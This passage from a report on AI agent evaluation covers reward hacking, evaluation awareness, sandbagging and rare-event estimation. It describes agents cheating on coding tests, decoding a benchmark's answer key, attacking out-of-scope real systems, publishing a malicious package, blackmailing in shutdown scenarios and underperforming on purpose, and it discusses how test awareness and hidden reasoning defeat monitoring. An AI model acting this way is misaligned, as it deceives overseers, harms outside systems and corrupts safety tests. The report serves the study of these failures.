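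An agent with no acceptable way to stop can only fail or cheat. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by submitting a set phrase if they found an error in the task. On the conflicting repair tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Ghosh saw a similar effect in a pilot with a small open model. When the prompt forbade editing the tests and told the agent to say so if the tests could not all pass, it admitted failure in all 12 runs. Without the second instruction, it declared the task done in 4 of 12, although half of those runs also had higher stakes. Testers should give the agent whatever way to stop the real product offers, and also test it without one, because some real tasks will have none.

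The next choice is the shortcut, which should be something that the task doesn't mention, that an agent could plausibly come across, and that leads to no harm. Closing one shortcut may leave others open. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer edit them but could still write code that special-cased them. The agent also needs the same tools in the test as in real use, since access to code repositories and other resources can change the behavior a test elicits, as *The Troy Moment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier audits. Putting the same shortcut into a task that the agent can solve honestly is useful because if the agent takes it there too, being stuck is not the explanation.

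A test that states its limits on scope measures whether the agent obeys them, while a test that leaves them unstated measures whether the agent infers the limits a sensible person would assume. The two can give very different results. On the conflicting puzzles, changing only the prompt's wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompts asked the agent to implement the description without editing the tests, and the strictest told it to stop and explain any flawed test. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. In Ghosh's study, adding one sentence that forbade special-casing cut the number of puzzles Sonnet 5.5 cheated on from 22 to 1, out of the same 60.

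Testers who study agents only under explicit limits will probably under-predict what agents do, because users rarely list everything an agent must not do. In July, AISI did not tell its agents to avoid manipulating people, and wrote afterwards that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary. Agents can also break explicit limits, as when OpenAI's ExploitGym instructions allowed only one approach and hundreds of agents went beyond it.

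A single sentence can create pressure to score well. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and a rule against gaming it. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Other forms of pressure have less consistent effects. Among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment, the cheating rate rose from 68% to 86% with messages about repeated failure but was 67% with a threat of shutdown. Ozer and Nti had planned to test the two kinds of message together, and the combined effect was too weak to pass their threshold. They separated them only after seeing the results, so the effect of repeated failure needs confirming. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised cheating from 33% to 38%.

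The effect of run length is harder to determine, because agents behave differently in different tests. In ExploitGym, agents joined the message board more often when they could reason for longer. In Ghosh's study, the median cheat came on the fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the special case into its first attempt, before running any test. Agents that had just failed several times in a row were no more likely to cheat. Short coding tests can therefore find agents that cheat early, but not those that go out of scope only after hours of failure. To find those, testers have to run the agent for as long as its users will and record when it first tries something out of scope.

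Agents also carry habits from one task to the next in a long session. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. A test that restarts the agent for every task will miss this carryover if the product keeps one session open all day.

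Studies also disagree about whether agents cheat more on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight models on twenty tasks, found that more models tended to attempt cheating on the harder ones. Both findings may be right, because a hard task gives an agent more reason to cheat but can also take more skill to cheat on.

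### Comparing two conditions

Because so many choices affect the rate, comparing rates across conditions is more informative than measuring a single rate. *Propensity Inference* (2026) gives the example of a model that resists shutdown in a scenario built to provoke resistance. From that result alone, testers can't tell whether the model is protecting itself or tends to interfere with whatever people have set up. They can distinguish the two by removing the threat to the model and checking whether it still interferes.

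It is hard to change only one factor at a time. Vaid attributes cheating by 30 of 68 agents to the sentence about acceptance, because only 4 of 68 agents cheated without it. But the agents that read the sentence worked alone, while the others worked in teams with an empty shared record. Vaid's conclusion is probably still right, since agents working alone in another of the experiments cheated only 7% of the time, but a third group working alone without the sentence would have settled it.

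In a cleaner comparison from Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 attempted the same 60 one-off puzzles twice. The second time, the system prompt also said that an AI reviewer would read the whole session to check for cheating.

| Condition | Cheats | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 22 of 60 | 37% | 26% to 49% |
| Standard prompt plus notice of a reviewer | 8 of 60 | 13% | 7% to 24% |

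The intervals don't quite overlap, which already suggests a real difference. Because both conditions used the same puzzles, a stronger test is to compare them puzzle by puzzle. With the notice, Sonnet stopped cheating on 15 puzzles and started on 1. If the notice had no effect, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 2 × (1 + 16) / 2¹⁶, or about 0.0005. Ghosh also gave the agent solvable puzzles, and it passed 29 of 30 both with and without the notice, so the notice had not simply made it overly cautious.

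With a quarter of the sample, the result would have been inconclusive. If the agent had cheated on 5 of 15 tasks in one condition and 2 of 15 in the other, the intervals would overlap, running from 15% to 58% and from 4% to 38%. Sixty tasks per condition is a sensible minimum for common behaviour like this, and rare behaviour needs far more.

Models differ in how much a change in conditions affects their behavior, as well as in how often they misbehave. Ozer and Nti told some agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file. Kimi K3's cheating fell from 57 of 60 runs to 26, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 97% to 75%, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's hardly changed.

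Five factors can be varied, each with two settings: a way out, a shortcut, stated limits, pressure and a long run. Testing every combination would take 32 conditions. Starting from the conditions closest to real use and changing one factor at a time takes six, or 360 runs with 60 tasks in each condition. This design can't show how factors combine, and the Hugging Face attack followed from several at once, so a seventh condition with every factor at its riskiest setting is worth the extra 60 runs.

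### Cheating that turns up in capability tests

Transcripts of tests run to measure skill often already contain evidence about propensity. AISI studied cheating in its hacking tests, using an AI monitor that it checked against examples people had identified. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is larger than chance would produce, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily change if the tests were repeated.

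These rates don't separate how often the models had a chance to take a shortcut from how willing they were to take one. Some tasks may have offered an easy shortcut and others none, and AISI did not set out to vary this. Still, the behaviour is more varied than what coding tests cover. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than their target, and probed the evaluation software for answers.

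Asking agents afterwards whether they cheated can't replace reading the transcripts. AISI's models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Ghosh's agents disclosed the special case in all 55 instances of cheating when asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it before Ghosh asked. If a tester asks for a report and the product doesn't, the agent will be more honest in testing than it is with users.

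CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own past transcripts and found cases where models had cheated successfully. Some had looked up published solutions to security challenges, and others had crashed a server with a flood of requests when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

Cheating can also make the capability score unreliable. METR found that in some of the apparently successful runs on the longest tasks, the agent had cheated, for example by hacking the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR (2026) had tested in its standard harness. It once extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

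| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's skill, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting the run as a success may overstate it. Testers should publish the cheating rate next to the score. They should also describe the harness's prompts and the wording of tasks, because METR believes both can affect how often a model cheats.

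### What the harness changes

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The company ran it with the light, generic system prompts it gives research models in evaluations, and again with the harness and system prompt of its Codex product. With the Codex set-up, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the light prompts.

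OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives no run counts, confidence intervals or absolute rates. It names the Codex harness in one passage and the ChatGPT harness in another. The harness and the prompt changed together, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which mattered more, though the effects of single sentences in the coding studies make the prompt a plausible candidate. OpenAI also describes a reduction that "can" occur, without giving the typical one.

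A forecast needs the baseline rate as well as the ratio. If agents with the light prompts compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.2%, or 2,000 cases in a million runs. If the baseline were 1%, the same drop would leave 100 cases in a million.

Even so, the experiment shows that a test with a bare harness can greatly overstate how often customers of the finished product will see the behavior. A developer that reports only the bare-harness rate could alarm people about a product that behaves much better.

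The opposite mistake, relying on a clean result from the product harness, is more dangerous because it can understate what the same model does in research runs, which often lack the product's prompts and safeguards. The July attack happened in such runs. Customers who build their own agents on a model may also leave out the product's system prompt. Developers should therefore test the model in both the product set-up and the barest set-up anyone at the company uses, and base containment for internal runs on the second result.

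### Good behaviour that does not carry over

A model's answers in conversation are a particularly unreliable guide to how it will act as an agent. Before their coding experiment, Ozer and Nti gave the same models written dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut, such as skipping a failing test to make a report look clean. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding runs as an agent. The comparison is imperfect because the dilemmas spelled out the dishonest option, while in the coding tasks the agent had to find it, as it would in real work. Anthropic's research on reward hacking in November 2025 likewise found that a model could pass chat-style tests and misbehave in agentic ones.

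Safety training can have the same gap. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where engineers planned to shut them down. They concluded that nearly all the relevant safety training had consisted of chat without tools. That had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat, but it did not prepare the models to act as agents.

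Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered its rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3%. But training on examples this close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the test became less able to detect the problem.

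A much smaller training set, about 3 million tokens, produced the same improvement on the test and better results in the audit. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These conversations looked nothing like the test, because the user had the dilemma and the assistant had no tools. So chat training can improve behaviour in agentic tasks, but good behaviour in a chat test is still weak evidence that the training has done so.

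Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic cases resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from those cases, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Anyone who relied on the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that the misbehavior was almost gone.

A tester who sees a near-zero score on a well-known test should ask the developer whether the model trained on anything similar. Outside testers may not get an answer, so they need scenarios they have never published. If a model does well on a public scenario and badly on a private one with the same temptation but a different setting and tools, the private result is the better basis for a forecast.

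## Checking whether the agent thinks it is being tested

A model can also score near zero on a misbehaviour test because it recognises the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users, so testers record too little misbehaviour. An agent that mistakes a real system for part of a test may attack it when it would otherwise have held back, which will surprise testers who excused the same conduct in a simulation. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

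### What gives a test away

*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) lists clues that an agent with tools can find, including the structure of the prompt, leftover harness files, programs that record the agent's actions, and tools that respond too quickly or not quite as the real ones would. Simulated people are another clue, because a language model usually plays them. Anthropic concedes that the messages in its simulations can read as machine-written, in which case the agent is right to conclude that it isn't dealing with real people.

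The task itself can also reveal that it is a test, which is a problem for tests built on impossible tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that combined the hardest ExploitGym problems with a decoy outside the permitted scope. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI found much more reasoning about grading and oversight in this test than in its simulation of ordinary work, and Astra's reasoning of this kind was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Some of the improvement may therefore be because Astra suspected a test and acted more cautiously.

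In March 2026 it emerged that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require long web searches. According to The Decoder, it began with an ordinary search, noticed the question's unusual structure, and worked out which benchmark it came from. It then found a copy of the encrypted answers and decoded all 1,266. In one case it confirmed the answer with a normal web search, and in another it submitted the decoded answer directly. Anthropic called this the first documented case of a model identifying and solving an evaluation without knowing in advance which one it was taking.

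Anthropic marked three newly discovered unintended solutions as wrong, which lowered the model's best single-agent result only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%. The case matters more for tests of behaviour, because an agent that can name a benchmark from the style of a question could probably also recognise a well-known safety scenario, and it would not need to decode anything.

### How often models suspect a test

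OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures awareness of being tested in three ways. The first is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use, which measures whether the model can tell when asked. The other two check whether the idea occurs to the model unprompted, by searching its reasoning for statements that it is being tested, or more broadly for any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

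| What the model saw | Model | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5.2 | Labelled as a test when asked | 5.4% |
| Simulated ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5.2 | Labelled as a test when asked | 5.1% |
| Traditional test sets | GPT-5.2 | Labelled as a test when asked | Almost 100% |
| Coding work by OpenAI staff, simulated | GPT-5.6 Sol | Awareness in reasoning | 2.8% |
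| Coding work by OpenAI staff, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | Awareness in reasoning | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | Several models | Awareness in reasoning | 0.76% |
| Apollo Research's scenarios, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | Awareness in reasoning | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research's scenarios, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | Awareness in reasoning | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | Awareness in reasoning | 50.6% |

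How often a model shows awareness of being tested depends at least as much on the test as on the model. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness about five times as often in Apollo's scenarios, which were built to draw out deception and sabotage, as in replayed office coding. The rate also rose with reasoning effort, so the large compute budgets that reveal an agent's full ability may also make it more suspicious, although longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to mention that it might be in a test.

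Rates of test awareness taken from a model's reasoning are probably too low, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic described this awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", and reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more often than earlier models had. But some suspicion is mistaken, as the 5.4% rate in real conversations shows, so testers need a baseline from real use before they treat a rate as high.

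In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that, given Astra's high awareness of being tested and the three days Apollo had spent testing it, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Ivanov noted in a forum post that Apollo had also cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

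### When suspicion improves behaviour

How far this distorts a forecast depends on which runs the model is suspicious in. The rate a test measures is an average:

measured rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not)

where s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Suppose s is a half, suspicion always prevents misbehaviour, and the suspicious runs are otherwise like the rest. Astra's 0.17% would then imply about 0.34% when it is not suspicious, still far below Sol's 36%. If suspicion arises mainly in runs where the temptation is strongest, the hidden misbehaviour could be much larger, and in the extreme case every suspicious run would have gone wrong. (Apollo's published awareness rate covers all its scenarios together, so the share in this one may differ.)

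To learn how a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion and see what the model does. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview by weakening the patterns of internal activity that represent being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, the altered model cooperated more with human misuse and harmful system prompts, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This suggests that tests overstate how well a model resists harmful requests more than they hide a tendency to escalate unprompted. That is mildly reassuring for agent testers, but the evidence comes from one model, and weakening an internal pattern may change more than the belief it is meant to represent.

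Changing what the agent is told about oversight had a larger effect in coding tests, where Sonnet 5.5 cheated much less after Ghosh added a notice about a reviewer. OpenAI has also written that awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results for current models. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, said in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that some alignment training had at least doubled this awareness in work on OpenAI's o3. If misbehaviour falls after such training, testers can't assume the whole improvement will carry over to real use.

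One way to check is to compare models again after dropping the runs in which either one's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, which covered 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 severe misalignment flags, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still could.

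### When an agent takes a real system for a test

Of the three models in Anthropic's July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was real and continued, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and an internal research model stopped. For its September assessment, Anthropic re-ran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw.

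| Model | What it wrote about the target | Effect of evidence that the target was real | What reliably stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, and part of the exercise | Almost none: it acted on the target in 67% of re-runs, against 69% before | A note prohibiting access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of re-runs instead of 11%, but acted about as often | An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet |
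| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a company's name | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of re-runs, and in none when the name was fictitious | A sentence inserted into its reasoning saying that the target was real |

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was acting on real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled a result as real only three times, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to publish the malicious package, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never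 did.

Mythos 5's stated belief also had little influence on what it did. Evidence that the system was real changed what the model wrote but had little effect on its actions. Even after the explicit statement, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead in 22% of re-runs. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model that has begun a course of action interprets new evidence in a way that lets it continue. Tools for reading the model's internal activity found signs of doubts it did not express, but Anthropic treats those results as inconclusive.

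Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. Asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that nobody had. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated either, but it assumed the machines it attacked were part of the exercise. A tester who searches transcripts only for the word "simulation" would miss both cases.

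The research model took more care, spending roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real. Most of the evidence indicated that it was, but the model concluded that it was inside a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Its later decision to stop is harder to interpret. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. When given an explicit way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its original target.

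These re-runs begin from transcripts in which a model had already gone wrong, and other models graded most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages. The re-runs are still the best evidence available on how a mistaken belief arises. Anthropic suggests one cause is that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards thinking it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the site or application was fake, which was true in training.

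This makes harmful acts in a simulated test hard to interpret. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the model treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. AISI had the same problem with Astra, which attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. AISI noted that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would act on real systems, and is running follow-up experiments to test whether it does.

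Until those results are in, testers should count a harmful act whether or not the agent wrote that it thought its surroundings were simulated, and report that stated belief beside it. Mythos 5 gave the same excuse when it was on the real internet. Tests should also mix signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had never run a hacking exercise that did this and had no solution within scope.

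### Where the comparison with malware fails

Security analysts have long dealt with malware that checks for signs that it is running in a sandbox. If it finds them, it may crash, stall or act like an ordinary program, and it does its damage only on a victim's machine. Aonzo and colleagues argue that an agent could come to do something similar if it works over many steps, can probe its surroundings, and has been selected or trained in a way that makes appearing safe useful. In the clearest demonstration they cite, researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave when the prompt stated a particular year, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. But a difference between test and real behaviour can come from training or the prompt without the agent planning it.

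Comparing agents to malware that detects sandboxes is useful because it treats the test as part of what the agent observes, but the effect can run in the opposite direction. Malware does less harm when it detects a sandbox, whereas the models in Anthropic's simulations took severe actions only when they believed at least part of the situation was fake. An obvious sandbox can therefore hide an agent's harmful behavior or make the agent look worse than it is, so neither an obvious nor a realistic setting is the safe choice for every model.

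Malware also relies on a check that a programmer wrote, which gives much the same answer each time, whereas an agent's judgement shifts with what it has already done, as Mythos 5's answers did. And an agent about to attack something ought to check whether it is in a sandbox, while malware has little innocent reason to. Aonzo and colleagues recommend treating such probing as a warning sign and limiting it. Applied strictly, that advice would penalise the research model for checking and pass Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered negligent for never testing systematically whether its environment was real. Recording what an agent does with the answer is more informative.

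### Making the test harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make scenarios more realistic, and for agents the hard part is simulating the tools. In June 2026, OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' agent sessions with a language model simulating the tools. At first, a judge comparing a replay with the original picked the replay as the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulator the original session, the code repository as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. With these additions, the judge picked the replay 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For Astra in September the figure was 42.6%, so realism needs to be checked again for every model.

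Tests can safely be only so realistic, because no simulation is as convincing as the real internet, and AISI's July test showed the risks of using the real one. Aonzo and colleagues suggest shadow execution, in which the agent uses interfaces like the real ones but the system holds irreversible actions for approval or doesn't carry them out. Agents may notice that their actions have no effect, so this works best for short tasks.

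Tests built from real usage don't require anyone to invent a convincing user. OpenAI introduced them in December 2025 as production evaluations and developed them into the method of Williams and colleagues, in which a new model continues real users' past conversations. GPT-5.2 was no more likely to think it was being tested in these conversations than in real traffic, as the table shows.

The forecasts were also better than those from deliberately difficult prompts. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, their method was no more accurate on average than assuming nothing would change, though it was closer on 8 of the 11 that changed substantially.

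This method has serious limits for agents. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and past conversations may not resemble what people ask of a more capable model. Replaying one final turn also can't reproduce an escalation that builds over days, and ordinary office work will contain few broken hacking exercises. Real usage is the right source for estimating common misbehaviour with ordinary users, but invented scenarios are still needed for rare, severe misbehaviour.

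Outside testers seldom have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public chat logs as a substitute. OpenAI reports that forecasts from 100,000 such conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from its own recent data. The public chats are accurate enough to be useful, but nothing comparable seems to exist for agent sessions.

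### Varying the harness and recording suspicion

Aonzo and colleagues also recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the harness, with different tool wrappers, logging and delays, and reporting the worst result. If behaviour changes when only the logging changes, the agent may be responding to signs of observation. However, picking the highest of several noisy rates overstates the risk. With five versions, 60 runs each and a true rate of 10% in all of them, the highest observed rate would average about 15%. Testers can correct for this by running the worst version again and reporting the rate from the new runs. The method also covers only the versions testers thought to build, which may all share an unnoticed clue that the agent is being tested.

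Recording test awareness takes relatively little work, since testers usually have the transcripts already. A useful report shows the rates of misbehaviour with and without voiced suspicion, whether the suspicion was correct, and how often the same model voices it in real use. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like tests it saw in training. That seems right when the model behaves well, but misbehaviour still counts when the model suspects a test.

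The split can't show cause, and it depends on what the model writes. OpenAI found that Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. For important conclusions, testers should also vary the clues and measure how behaviour changes, as Anthropic did in its re-runs. If the agent behaves the same with and without the clues, there are some grounds for trusting a clean result even if it suspects a test.

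### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. It matters for capability scores as well as for behaviour, because a model that fails on purpose makes an attempted escalation look less likely to succeed than it is.

Experiments have shown that models can deliberately underperform on tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could pursue a long-term goal. Apollo found that goals in the system prompt strongly influenced the model's deceptive behaviour, so the result shows that GPT-5 can do this under such conditions, but not how often it would do so unprompted. When OpenAI tested Astra with direct instructions, the model underperformed without its monitors noticing.

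Nobody knows how often models do this in ordinary tests. A failed attempt looks much the same whether or not the model meant to fail, and testers who can't rely on the reasoning text have little else to go on. Transformer quoted OpenAI's admission that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was already doing so on safety-related tasks it disliked. Williams works close to the model, so his suspicion is informed, but it isn't a measurement of how often Astra sandbags.

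The practical defence against a model holding back is the elicitation work that capability testing already requires. Training the model further on the tasks makes it harder to hold back. If its score jumps after a little training, testers should investigate, although ordinary learning can also cause a jump. They can also compare a dangerous skill with harmless ones that rely on the same abilities. If a model writes excellent software but fails simple tasks in a security test, they should read the transcripts before accepting the score as the limit of its ability.

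## Estimating rare behaviour from a limited number of runs

An agent that neither recognises a test nor holds back can still pass if the testers run the test too few times. When a behaviour never appears in a test, testers can calculate how common it could still be, and they can sometimes forecast its rate. Both calculations usually assume that runs are independent, but the runs in the Hugging Face attack were not.

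### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs and no run affects another. The chance that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and it is accurate enough for about 30 runs or more. The true rate may be far below 3/n, or zero, but if it were higher, at least 95% of tests of n runs would have produced at least one event.

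| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Events at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

AISI's long hacking runs cost $10 each on average. At that price, the runs in the last row would cost about $3 million for one model in one set of conditions. If an event occurs once in n runs, the upper limit on its rate is about 4.7/n, and if it occurs twice, the limit is about 6.3/n. One escalation in 300 runs is therefore compatible with a rate as high as 1.6%.

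Only runs in which something could have gone wrong should count towards n. In the example at the start of this report, only 10 of the 500 test runs contained an out-of-scope route. With n = 500, the rule gives a limit of 0.6% for runs like those in the test. For runs that contain a route, n is 10, and the exact formula gives a limit of 26%. If a fifth of the runs in real use contain a route, up to 5% of all real runs could include an attempt, nearly nine times the 0.6% the tester would have reported. If the reviewer misses half of all events, the limit also doubles.

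Replaying real conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million; the chance is about one in ten. Before inspecting the data on GPT-5.4 in real use, they committed to a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more. That rate is the upper limit the rule of three gives after 100,000 conversations with no failures.

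Measuring the rate of a rare behaviour takes more runs than ruling out a rate that high. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes around a million samples. That many samples would contain about ten events, enough to place the true rate between roughly half and twice the observed rate.

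### Forecasting from the tail

A tester who can't afford 300,000 runs can get more out of each one by measuring how close the agent came to misbehaving. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to do this for single responses. A query that draws a harmful answer once in 100 tries looks safe to a tester who sends it once. They call that 1% its elicitation probability, and found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries grow predictably as the set gets larger. The forecast takes four steps:

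1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many responses or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular response.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n, since the riskiest query will be roughly the one in n that scores highest. This gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

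The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

In the following invented example, a tester has 1,000 queries, and the fitted line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
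| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces the behaviour one time in 15, even though the tester has probably never seen it. A deployment can also be risky without any such query. The chance that the behaviour occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces it. If each of 100,000 queries has a probability of 1 in 100,000, that chance is 63%.

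Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the worst 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

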